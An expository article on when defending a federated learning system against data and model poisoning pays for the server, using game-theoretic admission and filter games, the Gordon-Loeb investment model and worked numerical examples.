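# When defending a federated learning system against poisoning attacks pays for the defender

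## Federated learning, poisoning and what it means for a defence to pay

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or cars. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients into a shared model. Sending changes instead of data saves bandwidth, because a trained model usually takes up much less space than the data used to train it.

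The server never sees the data. It has to take each client's changes largely on trust, so someone who controls a few clients can use them to corrupt the shared model, which is called poisoning. The server can reject clients, filter what they send, or make attacks unprofitable. Each of these defences takes money or computation, or makes the model less accurate, and the attack may never come, so the server can easily lose more by defending than it saves. Whether it does depends partly on how the attacker responds, which is why much of the literature models the problem as a game.

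### One training round

Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure for a network of radio sensors that learn to tell two types of signal apart:

1. The server sends every client the design of the model and its current parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
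3. The clients send their trained versions back.
4. The server averages them and sends out the result.
5. Clients and server repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model stops improving or a set number of rounds has passed.

In their experiments each client held 1,000 samples, the model had 14,626 parameters, and training ran for 100 rounds.

The plain average in step 4 is the weak point. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) write it as the sum of all n updates divided by n, and point out that it is highly sensitive to malicious clients because every update carries equal weight. Suppose three clients propose to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The average is 1.0. If the third client sends −10 instead, the average becomes (0.9 + 1.0 − 10) / 3 = −2.7. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction, by almost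 three times as much as it should have moved in the right one, even though two of the three clients were honest and nearly agreed. With 100 clients, the same substitution would shift the average by only 0.11, but plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker could send a larger number.

A server that took the median (the middle value) would have got 0.9, close to the honest answer. The median is a robust aggregation rule, a way of combining updates that limits the influence of outliers. It works only while most clients are honest. If two of the three clients were malicious, the attacker could set the median too. Shome and Eiers also assume an honest majority for their filter, and say that any defence relying on the majority's behaviour needs this assumption.

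### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can corrupt a client's training data and let the client train on them as normal (data poisoning), or skip the training and manipulate the update directly (model poisoning). Shome and Eiers explain that model poisoning is stronger because the update no longer has to be something that ordinary training could produce. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a 2026 review, cites work which found that wrongly labelled data can do rather little in a federation, since averaging with honest updates dilutes their effect. A defence against a weak attack can prevent only a little damage, so the strength of the attack affects whether a defence pays as well as how it should be designed.

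*GShield* (2025) also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Untargeted attacks lower the model's overall accuracy. Targeted attacks change its output only on particular inputs. In the best-known kind, the backdoor attack, the output changes only when an input contains a hidden trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that monitoring ordinary performance figures will usually reveal an untargeted attack because the drop is large, but describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

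A server that measures its losses by overall accuracy will therefore record a loss from an untargeted attack but almost none from a targeted one. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) train a model to detect falsified safety messages between vehicles, while an attacker alters the features of some training messages but leaves their labels unchanged. As the number of compromised vehicles grew, accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, but the attack succeeded more often. They therefore measure losses by the attack's success rate instead of accuracy.

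A harmful update does not have to look as odd as the −10 above. Several known attacks keep every value within a plausible range and still distort the average. But a distortion large enough to matter is usually easier to detect than a small one that does little damage. *StratFL* (2026) represents this trade-off with an explicit weight in the attacker's objective that balances doing damage against staying hidden.

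### Some game theory

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player, which is a number that depends on everyone's actions. Here the players are the server and the attacker. The server's payoff rises with the quality of the model and falls with the resources the server uses. The attacker's payoff rises with the damage it causes and falls with the resources it uses to cause it.

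A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff, given the other player's action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own action. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) states the condition formally as u_i(a) ≥ u_i(a′) for every player i, where a is the equilibrium and a′ differs from it only in player i's action. An equilibrium is a prediction of what self-interested players will choose, and the outcome need not be good for any of them.

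Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. Suppose the filter makes attacks unprofitable. If the server always runs it, the attacker stops attacking. The filter then wastes money, so the server switches it off, and the attacks resume. Such a game can still have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player picks its action at random, with probabilities such that neither player can gain by changing its own.

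In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. A server that publicly commits to a filter is trying to move first. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, studied a firm that sets a security budget against a hacker. They found that the firm did best when it moved first and less well when both moved at once. It generally did worse still when it ignored the game and treated the hacker's effort as a number to estimate, unless the estimate was close to the truth.

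Real training takes many rounds, and the two sides mostly cannot see each other's moves. *StratFL* models this as a repeated game in which the server forms beliefs about the attacker from the updates it receives, and the attacker forms beliefs about the server from the shared models it gets back. Games with one decision per side and known costs leave out the repeated rounds and the changing beliefs, but they give conditions simple enough to check by hand.

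### Four costs, and a warning about "defence cost"

Four symbols cover the costs in these models. The small letters are prices per client and the capitals are totals.

| Symbol | Who pays | What for |
|---|---|---|
| c_A | attacker | each client it poisons |
| C_A | attacker | a whole attack |
| c_D | server | each client it admits to training |
| C_D | server | running a defence as a whole |

If every poisoned client costs the attacker the same amount, c_A, an attack on m clients costs C_A = m × c_A. c_D and C_D are not linked in this way because they cover different expenses, although the published models call both "defence cost".

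In the 2023 admission game of Sagduyu and colleagues, the server decides how many clients to admit, and c_D is the cost of the communication and computation that each admitted client requires. The server bears this cost even if no attacker exists. Turning a client away saves c_D but loses whatever that client's data would have added. In their 2026 filter game, the server decides whether to run a filter, and the defence cost is the cost of running it. The 2026 paper also writes this cost with a small letter, although it covers the whole defence (C_D in the table), and does the same with the attacker's cost. A higher defence cost therefore means fewer admitted clients in the 2023 game and less filtering in the 2026 game.

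Defence has a further meaning in work on privacy. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) treats the server as a curious attacker that tries to reconstruct the clients' private data from their updates. The clients are the defenders and bear the protection cost, so none of the paper's figures for it measure a server's cost of defending against poisoning.

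Both games by Sagduyu and colleagues subtract costs directly from an accuracy or a success probability, so a c_D of 0.01 means that admitting one client is as bad for the server as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Converting this cost into money requires an estimate of what a percentage point of accuracy is worth, which neither game includes.

### Three tests of whether a defence pays

Papers on this subject often call a defence worthwhile, resilient or sustainable without agreeing on what that requires. They use at least three different conditions.

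- The marginal test: the defence reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Write Δ for the benefit of defence, meaning the fall in the attack's success rate that the defence brings about when an attack comes. If an attack comes with probability p and a successful one costs the server V, the condition is p × Δ × V ≥ C_D. In the filter game V is 1, and against a certain attack the condition shrinks to C_D ≤ Δ.
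- The total test: the server's whole payoff, after the remaining damage and all costs, is at least what it would get by not running the federation. The payoff in the admission game, accuracy minus c_D times the number of admitted clients, is the sort of quantity this test needs. The alternative is not always zero. With two equally common types of signal, guessing is right half the time, so accuracy minus costs would have to beat 0.5.
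- The deterrence test: an attack costs the attacker at least as much as it gains, so a rational attacker stays away. In the filter game this holds without any filter when C_A is at least the success rate of an attack on an undefended server. If the attacker knows that the filter is running, a smaller C_A is enough, because the attack then succeeds less often.

The word "sustainable" best describes a defence that leaves the server at least as well off, after all costs, as its best alternative. That alternative may be running undefended or shutting the federation down, so a sustainable defence has to pass both the marginal and the total test. Deterrence depends instead on whether attacking pays for the attacker, so a defence can pay for itself while attacks continue, or deter every attack but cost the server far too much.

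A made-up example shows how the marginal and total tests can give different results. A company runs a federation whose model is worth $100,000 a year to it. Payments to clients and other running costs come to $70,000. An attack would destroy $60,000 of the model's value. A filter costs $15,000, reduces that loss to $20,000, and does no harm when there is no attack.

| Situation (thousands of dollars) | Model's value | Damage | Running costs | Filter | Result |
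|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no filter | 100 | −60 | −70 | 0 | −30 |
| Attack, filter on | 100 | −20 | −70 | −15 | −5 |
| No attack, filter on | 100 | 0 | −70 | −15 | 15 |

If the attack is certain, the filter costs $15,000 and saves $40,000, so it easily passes the marginal test. It fails the total test because the company still loses $5,000 a year and would do better to close the federation. Reporting only the saving would hide this loss.

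If the chance of an attack is below 37.5%, the filter costs more than it saves on average, and the company should run without it. Above 75%, the federation loses money even with the filter. The filter is sustainable only between those figures. If it also deterred the attacker, the company would be in the bottom row and $15,000 ahead, so deterrence can be worth far more to a server than the damage the filter blocks directly.

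### The older benchmark: Gordon and Loeb

Economists asked how much to spend on security well before federated learning existed. The standard starting point is a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm owns some information. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm does nothing more, and then costs the firm a sum λ. The expected loss is therefore v × t × λ. By spending z the firm lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), and it picks the z that maximises

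(v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z.

This applies the marginal test to how much the firm spends on defence, instead of to a yes-or-no choice. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model assumes that perfectly safe information stays safe, that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged, and that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages, and it covers a single period and a single threat. For two families of breach functions S that meet these conditions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. It is often well below that. For example, with one of their functions, t × λ at $400,000 and a breach probability of one half, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best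 level of spending is about $41,400, or about 21% of that loss.

They also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the most worth protecting. In one of the two families, spending should fall to zero when vulnerability is very high, because a given sum then achieves too little. The same reasoning applies to a filter. Its value depends on how much it reduces the loss, and it may barely do so in a badly exposed federation.

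The 37% limit does not hold for every breach function. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that later work extended it to all functions where each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before. Outside that class it can fail. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all the original conditions but have optimal spending of up to 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure comes arbitrarily close to 100%. In these cases a finite sum is enough to remove nearly all the risk.

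Gordon and Loeb's result is hard to apply to a federation for a more basic reason. They say it depends critically on new security measures having no fixed cost, but the cost of a filter that a server either runs or does not run is almost entirely fixed. In the example above, with the attack certain, the filter would be worth buying at any price up to $40,000, two thirds of the $60,000 at stake.

A larger omission is that the attacker does not respond to the defence. The probability of an attack, t, is constant, so the firm can make attacks fail but cannot make them rarer. Gordon and Loeb mention an exception in a footnote: if every employee with access counts as a threat, restricting access reduces the threat. A federated learning server does roughly the same when it limits which clients can join. Willemson also notes that the model leaves out any effect of security spending on the price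 of an attack. More recent versions make the attacks more realistic but not strategic. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), attacks arrive in bursts, each making the next more likely for a while, and the defender adjusts its spending as they come. The timing of the attacks still does not depend on how well the target has protected itself.

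Ebel and Mitra's model includes an attacker who reacts to the defender. The defender moves first and sets the probability s that any one attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s and chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds. The attacker makes no attempts if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to this level the "price of deterrence".

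In one of their cases, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt has a three in four chance of success before the defender spends anything. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first makes more attempts, up to about 3.7 when spending reaches 2.15. The number of attempts then falls, reaching zero when spending reaches 6.88. Deterring the attacker at that price is the defender's cheapest option, since doing nothing has an expected cost of about 9.3. For the same system facing a single attack that is certain to occur, the Gordon–Loeb formula gives an optimal spend of about 1.74. Spending that amount against this attacker would bring the defender's total expected cost to about 8.6, because the attacker is still increasing its effort at that level of spending.

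In this model, whether the defender should pay for full deterrence, spend a moderate amount, or spend nothing depends on the figures, and a small change in initial vulnerability can change which is best. This assumes that the defender knows c and G. A defender that overestimates the attacker's gain spends more than deterrence requires, while one that underestimates it spends too little to deter the attacker, so the attacks continue.

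## Choosing how many clients to admit

In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender spends resources to make each attack less likely to succeed. A federated learning server can also take the cruder approach of admitting fewer clients. A client it rejects cannot poison the model, but may well have been honest. Sagduyu and colleagues (2023) use a game to study how many clients a server should admit when an attacker chooses how many to poison.

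How many clients a server should admit depends heavily on what poisoning costs the attacker. In the worked example below, if the attack is cheap, the server does no better than it would by admitting nobody and guessing. If the attack is expensive enough, the server can admit everyone and the attacker won't attack.

### The task and its accuracies

The clients are radio sensors at random locations. They learn to distinguish BPSK, which encodes data by switching a radio wave between two phases, from QPSK, which switches it between four. Networks that share a frequency band with other users, such as military radar, need such classifiers to recognise whose signal they are receiving. Each sample has 16 phase shifts and 16 power readings, and is labelled 0 for BPSK or 1 for QPSK. After the 100 rounds of training, Sagduyu and colleagues test the shared model on 1,000 new samples drawn from all the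 sensors.

The attacker poisons a client by changing the labels on that client's samples. Each poisoned client costs the attacker c_A, which covers eavesdropping, computing and jamming. The server has a cost of c_D for each client it admits.

Everything else in the game follows from U(k|i), the accuracy of the shared model when the server admits i clients and k of them are poisoned. Sagduyu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as k rises with i fixed, and rises with i when k is fixed, because the extra clients are honest. The figures below are illustrative and follow the same pattern. The three without poisoning come from an example in *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (Sagduyu, 2022), and the other three are made up.

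| Clients admitted | None poisoned | One poisoned | Two poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the server admits no clients, it has no trained model, so it guesses and is right half the time. A model trained on wrong labels can be less accurate than guessing.

Accuracy may level off after very few clients. Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (*Federated Learning for Distributed Spectrum Sensing in NextG Communication Networks*, 2022) trained the same kind of classifier on the same two signals. Their setup had no attacker, and the sensors exchanged models directly instead of through a server. Five sensors in a line reached 91.0% accuracy, and 20 sensors at random positions reached 92.2%. The comparison is rough because layout also affects accuracy (six sensors in a star reached only 82.4%). But if c_D were 0.01, the 15 extra sensors would add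 0.15 to the defender's cost and only about 0.01 to accuracy.

Shi and colleagues also reduced communication without excluding any clients. When each of the 20 sensors sent its model in only a quarter of the rounds, on average, accuracy was still 91.1%. At a tenth of the rounds, it was 88.7%. A server whose c_D comes mostly from communication could therefore lower c_D this way before turning clients away.

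### The best and worst possible choice of clients

Suppose that m of n clients are poisoned and the server admits i of them. Sagduyu and colleagues first work out the two extremes:

- Best case: the server rejects as many poisoned clients as it can, so k = max(m − (n − i), 0).
- Worst case: it admits as many poisoned clients as it can, so k = min(m, i).

If three of ten clients are poisoned, a server that admits four could let in anywhere from zero to three poisoned clients. If it admits eight, it rejects only two, so at least one poisoned client gets in.

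These extremes set upper and lower limits on the server's payoff. To reach the upper limit, the server would have to identify the poisoned clients, which it cannot do in this game.

### Two clients

Sagduyu and colleagues consider two clients. Each takes part with probability q, and the attacker poisons each with probability p. Either the server decides independently whether to admit each client, or the clients decide for themselves. Each client's payoff is the accuracy of the shared model, minus c_D if it takes part.

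Write A₁ and A₂ for the expected accuracy with one and with two clients taking part, given p. When q is strictly between 0 and 1, their condition for the clients comes down to

c_D = q × (A₂ − A₁) + (1 − q) × (A₁ − U(0|0)).

The right-hand side is the accuracy that a client expects to add by joining, which depends on whether the other client has joined. The attacker's condition is

c_A = q² × [p × (U(1|2) − U(2|2)) + (1 − p) × (U(0|2) − U(1|2))] + q(1 − q) × (U(0|1) − U(1|1)).

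Here the right-hand side is the accuracy that the attacker expects to destroy by poisoning one more client.

Sagduyu and colleagues report that clients become less willing to take part as the defence cost rises. They say the attacker responds by attacking more to increase its impact, so its payoff does not fall as the cost rises.

This is not true for all accuracies. The attacker incurs c_A for each poisoned client even if that client never takes part, so a drop in participation normally makes poisoning less worthwhile. With the illustrative accuracies and c_A = 0.1, solving the two conditions gives q ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.49 when c_D is 0.05. Doubling c_D to 0.10 barely changes q but lowers p to about 0.37, so a higher defence cost leads to fewer attacks.

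Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, explains why results like this are common. In a game with no equilibrium in fixed actions, changing one player's payoffs changes how the other player behaves. In one of his examples, harsher penalties change how often the police enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes. In the admission game, a higher c_D makes joining less attractive, so clients will keep mixing between joining and staying out only if a lower risk of attack offsets the change.

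The effect Sagduyu and colleagues describe can still occur. If most clients take part and one honest client largely cancels out a poisoned one, an extra client is worth more when attacks are common. c_D then has to be higher when attacks are more common to keep clients willing to join.

In the two-client game, clients sometimes stay out even when nobody is attacking, so some of what looks like defence is free-riding, meaning that clients use the shared model without contributing to it. With p = 0 and the illustrative accuracies, the first condition gives q = 5 × (0.3 − c_D) for c_D between 0.1 and 0.3, the same result as in Sagduyu's earlier game about free-riders. At c_D = 0.2 each client joins half the time, so nobody joins a quarter of the time and both join another quarter. Accuracy minus total costs averages 0.55, compared with 0.60 if the server admitted just one client. In Sagduyu's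 experiments with the radio classifier, uncoordinated decisions of this kind reduced the clients' total payoff by up to 17.9% with two clients and 25.4% with three.

The attacker's condition also has a technical flaw, because it only rules out gains from changing the attack probability for one client at a time, while a single attacker can change both together. Unless the second poisoned client does exactly as much damage as the first, the attacker can gain by doing so, and the solution is not strictly a Nash equilibrium. With the illustrative accuracies, the attacker would gain only about 0.001 by always poisoning both clients, so the flaw hardly affects the numbers above.

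### Any number of clients

The game for n clients is simpler because each side makes one decision. The server chooses how many clients to admit, i, and the attacker chooses how many to poison, m. The attacker picks its m clients at random, without knowing which ones the server will admit. The chance that exactly k of the admitted clients are poisoned is

(i choose k) × (n − i choose m − k) / (n choose m).

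If the defender admits clients at random, the number of poisoned clients admitted follows the hypergeometric distribution, as does the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn. Suppose three of ten clients are poisoned and the defender admits four. Of the 210 possible selections, 35 include no poisoned client, a chance of about 17%. The chance of admitting exactly one is 50%, exactly two 30%, and all three about 3%.

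Writing E[U(k|i)] for the accuracy averaged over these chances, the payoffs are

- server: U_D = E[U(k|i)] − i × c_D
- attacker: U_A = −E[U(k|i)] − m × c_A

Sagduyu and colleagues report that as the number of clients, n, grows, the server's payoff per client falls and the attacker's payoff rises. They attribute this to two factors: it is easier to poison some clients among many, and admitting more clients adds to the server's cost. When they raise both the server's and the attacker's costs, the attacker's payoff falls. This helps offset the server's higher cost, and eventually the server ends up better off than before.

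### Admitting clients blindly

The server in this game has no information about individual clients, so it can only reject them at random, which on average removes honest and poisoned ones in the same proportion. If it admits i clients, i × m/n of them are poisoned on average, so the expected poisoned share is m/n for any i. In the example with ten clients, that share is 30% whether the server admits four or all ten.

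With the illustrative accuracies, if one of the two clients is poisoned, admitting one at random gives an average accuracy of 0.55, while admitting both gives 0.60. The only benefit of admitting just one is therefore the saving in c_D. If both clients are poisoned, accuracy is 0.3 with one admitted, 0.2 with both and 0.5 with neither, so the server's only real protection is to shut the federation down.

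Blind selection can hurt the defender if the server uses a robust aggregation rule. The rule fails when most of the sampled clients are poisoned, which is more likely in a small random sample than in a large one. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied servers that draw a new random sample of clients in every round. A server that draws one client per round needs every client it draws to be honest. With 10% of clients malicious and 500 rounds, the chance of that is practically zero.

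They calculated that with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, sampling 26 per round is enough to avoid a malicious majority in all 500 rounds with 99% probability. For 1,500 rounds, the server needs to sample 29. With 30 malicious clients, training failed in their experiments when the server sampled fewer than 30. They also found a higher threshold beyond which larger samples do little more to reduce the error that malicious clients cause. A server that admits very few clients out of caution may therefore make itself easier to attack, while one that samples far above the second threshold may be incurring c_D for clients it doesn't need.

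Blind selection can protect the server if it repeats the draw and trains a separate model each time. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), the server trains many shared models, each on a different random subset of k clients, and combines their predictions by vote. The result of the vote provably stays the same as long as the number of malicious clients is below a certain bound. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious and each model uses 10 clients. About 58% of the possible subsets then contain no malicious client, so clean models have a majority. If the server trained only one model, it would have a 42% chance of including at least one malicious client. The drawback of voting is that the server has to repeat training for every model.

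### An equivalent zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The n-client game is not zero-sum, because both players pay costs that the other does not receive. It becomes zero-sum if each player's payoff also includes the other player's costs as a gain:

- server: E[U(k|i)] − i × c_D + m × c_A
- attacker: −E[U(k|i)] − m × c_A + i × c_D

The two payoffs now add up to zero, and neither player's best choice changes. The server cannot influence m, so adding m × c_A to its payoff raises all its options by the same amount. The same goes for the attacker and i × c_D. In *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that adding terms that depend only on the opponent's action leaves every best response unchanged. The equilibria therefore stay the same.

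This helps because Sagduyu and colleagues define the equilibrium as a pair of fixed numbers, i* and m*, which may not exist. An equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists in two-player games with finitely many actions, by a theorem of Nash's that *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) restates. It is also easy to find when the game is zero-sum. The server chooses the probabilities for its actions that maximize its guaranteed payoff whatever the attacker does, and the attacker chooses the probabilities that minimize the highest payoff the server can get.

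The two players can also reach this equilibrium by trial and error. In fictitious play, each player keeps choosing its best response to the other's average behaviour so far. Chen and colleagues note that this always converges in two-player zero-sum games and in games with the same best responses as a zero-sum game, so it also converges in the admission game. Neither player needs to know the other's costs, but the server would need to see how many clients the attacker poisoned in the past, which it usually can't.

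### A worked example

Take the illustrative accuracies, two clients, c_D = 0.05 and c_A = 0.1. Each cell gives the server's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attacker poisons 0 | Poisons 1 | Poisons 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server admits 0 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.60 | 0.50, −0.70 |
| Admits 1 | 0.75, −0.80 | 0.50, −0.65 | 0.25, −0.50 |
| Admits 2 | 0.80, −0.90 | 0.50, −0.70 | 0.10, −0.40 |

For example, if the server admits one client and the attacker poisons one, the server admits the poisoned client half the time. Expected accuracy is (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55. The server's payoff is 0.50 after subtracting c_D, and the attacker's is −0.55 − 0.10 = −0.65.

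No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the attacker poisons neither client, the server admits both. The attacker then poisons both, so the server admits neither. The attacker then stops spending resources on attacks that achieve nothing, and the cycle starts again.

To find the mixed equilibrium, we add 0.1 × m to the server's payoffs. In this table, the server wants a high number and the attacker wants a low one.

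| | Attacker poisons 0 | Poisons 1 | Poisons 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server admits 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Admits 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Admits 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

1. Suppose the server admits one client with probability x and otherwise nobody. The three columns then average 0.50 + 0.25x, 0.60 and 0.70 − 0.25x. They are all equal at x = 0.4, which guarantees the server 0.60.
2. Suppose the attacker poisons both clients half the time and otherwise nobody. The three rows then average 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, so the server cannot get more than 0.60.
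3. The value of the zero-sum game is therefore 0.60. The attacker poisons one client on average, so the server's actual payoff is 0.60 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.50.

The server gets exactly what it would get by admitting no clients. By the total test, the federation is not worth running for its own sake, because the server could do equally well by closing it and guessing.

Now raise c_A to 0.3. The server's payoffs stay the same, but the attacker's get worse.

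| | Attacker poisons 0 | Poisons 1 | Poisons 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server admits 0 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.80 | 0.50, −1.10 |
| Admits 1 | 0.75, −0.80 | 0.50, −0.85 | 0.25, −0.90 |
| Admits 2 | 0.80, −0.90 | 0.50, −0.90 | 0.10, −0.80 |

There is still no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices. In the mixed equilibrium, the server admits one client half the time and both clients the other half. The attacker then gets −0.85 from poisoning either nobody or both clients, and −0.875 from poisoning one. It is indifferent between the first two options, and it poisons both clients a quarter of the time and nobody the rest of the time. Against that, the server gets 0.50 from admitting nobody, 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 from admitting one client, and 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.625 from admitting both, so its equilibrium payoff is 0.625.

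Once c_A reaches 0.35, the attacker has no net gain from attacking. Poisoning both clients lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.2, a gain of 0.7 for the attacker, but costs at least 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. Poisoning one client gains 0.3 and costs at least 0.35. The attacker therefore does not attack, and the server admits both clients for a payoff of 0.80.

The same method gives the equilibrium for every attack cost:

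| c_A | What the server does | Clients poisoned on average | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | admits one with probability 4 × c_A, otherwise nobody | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | admits both with probability 10 × c_A − 2.5, otherwise one | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| above 0.35 | admits both | 0 | 0.80 |

The server's payoff rises in steps as the attacker's cost, c_A, increases. (The 2026 filter game of Sagduyu and colleagues similarly has four regimes.) Raising c_A from 0.1 to 0.2 changes how often the server admits a client, but not how many clients the attacker poisons on average, and the server gains nothing. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the server's payoff by 0.125. A measure that raises c_A slightly can therefore be worthless or very valuable to the server, depending on whether it takes c_A over a threshold. When c_A is exactly 0.25, there are several equilibria, and the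 server's payoff can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.625.

### Checking the reported results against the example

Sagduyu and colleagues reported that a higher defence cost leads to more attacks in the two-client game. This example also shows the opposite, with a higher defence cost leading to fewer attacks. At c_A = 0.1, the attacker poisons 1.2 − 4 × c_D clients on average, so doubling c_D from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the average from 1 to 0.8. The server admits one client 40% of the time at both values of c_D, as Tsebelis's argument implies.

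Their finding that higher costs on both sides can help the server does hold in the example. Start from c_A = 0.1 and c_D = 0.05, where the server gets 0.50:

- Doubling both costs leaves the server at 0.50, because attacks still pay.
- Tripling both raises its payoff to 0.65. The server now admits only one client, and poisoning that client's data would cost the attacker more than it gained.
- Quadrupling both brings the payoff down to 0.60. The attacker was already staying away, so the server just pays more for its one client.

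So the server gains when higher costs deter the attacker, but after that, further increases in its own costs lower its payoff again. The higher c_D helps the server only indirectly, by making a second client not worth admitting. At the lower c_D, the server has an incentive to admit both clients, which makes attacking worthwhile. If only c_A had tripled, to 0.3, the server would have got 0.625, slightly less than the 0.65 it gets when both costs triple.

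The reported fall in the server's payoff per client is weaker evidence that large federations are vulnerable. The server's total equilibrium payoff is between 0.5 and 1 for any n, because it can always get 0.5 by admitting nobody and accuracy cannot exceed 1. Dividing by n gives between 0.25 and 0.5 per client with two clients and between 0.05 and 0.1 with ten, so the payoff per client falls even if nobody attacks. The attacker's total payoff is between −1 and 0, so dividing it by a growing n would also push it towards zero. Total payoffs would be more informative, especially since keeping the same share of clients poisoned takes the attacker more resources as n grows.

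### Announcing the policy, and finding out who is poisoned

In the game, both sides choose at the same time. A server that can publicly commit to its choice first may do better. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that a defender who moves first does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. This is because the defender can always commit to its equilibrium strategy.

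In the example with c_A = 0.3, a server that publicly commits to admitting one client gets 0.75 instead of 0.625, because the attacker's best response is to stay away. If the server instead announces that it will admit both clients slightly less than half the time and one client otherwise, the attacker still stays away and the server gets almost 0.775. Even at c_A = 0.1, the server can get almost 0.60 by announcing that it will admit one client slightly less than 40% of the time and nobody otherwise. The odds are nearly the same as in the simultaneous game, so the server gains only because the attacker has seen them and knows that an attack would leave it worse off on average.

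This works only if the attacker believes the announcement. The attacker has reason to doubt it, because once the attacker stays away, the server would get 0.80 by quietly admitting both clients. Korzhyk and colleagues also point out that some attackers act without finding out what the defender does, if that is expensive or difficult. The simultaneous game is the better model for those attackers.

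A server that knew which of the two clients were poisoned would admit only the clean ones. Poisoning both would then lower accuracy only from 0.9 to 0.5, so it would no longer be worthwhile for the attacker once c_A reached 0.2, instead of 0.35. At c_A = 0.3, the server would get 0.80 instead of 0.625. At c_A = 0.1, though, the attacker would still poison both clients, and the server would still be left with 0.50 because it would have no clean client to admit.

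*StratFL* offers an imperfect version of this knowledge. The server tests each client's model on a private dataset in every round. Honest training should normally improve on the last shared model, so the server treats a client as suspect and gives its updates less weight if its model repeatedly fails to do so. In experiments on two standard image datasets, the method improved accuracy by 10% compared with existing defences. But it needs suitable test data and an extra evaluation of every client's model in every round, and the admission game includes neither requirement.

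## Choosing whether to run a filter at all

A defender who turns clients away loses honest data along with poisoned data. The defender can instead admit every client and filter the data they train on. Sagduyu and colleagues (2026) study when such a filter is worth running. In their game, the defender chooses whether to run the filter and the attacker chooses whether to attack, so there are four possible outcomes.

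If an attack is certain, running the filter is worthwhile when its cost, C_D, is below the benefit of defence, Δ. But if the filter would make attacking unprofitable, the attack is no longer certain, and the attacker and defender each choose at random whether to attack or filter. In the example below, the defender can then halve its losses by announcing how often it filters.

### Vehicles that check each other's messages

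Connected vehicles regularly broadcast their position, speed and acceleration so that others can avoid a collision. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) explains that digital certificates prove who sent a message but not that its contents are correct, so vehicles also need a way to recognise false messages. The filter game uses the paper's dataset, which comes from simulated traffic. According to the dataset's website, VeReMi, the simulation covers about 1.61 square kilometres of Luxembourg City, and the attacker share is 30% in every run. The dataset's makers chose that share, so the data can't show how common false messages are on real roads.

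Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, used the rush-hour part of the dataset, which has 64,779 messages and 100 vehicles. Ninety-four of the vehicles had data, with an average of 689 training messages each. Vehicles that trained alone classified 68.1% of messages correctly on average, and federated learning raised this to 80.0%.

In this setting, each vehicle averages its model with its neighbours' models, and what it has learned spreads through the network without a central server. The 2026 paper uses the same arrangement, so the defender in the filter game is whoever decides whether the vehicles run the filter, such as a fleet operator.

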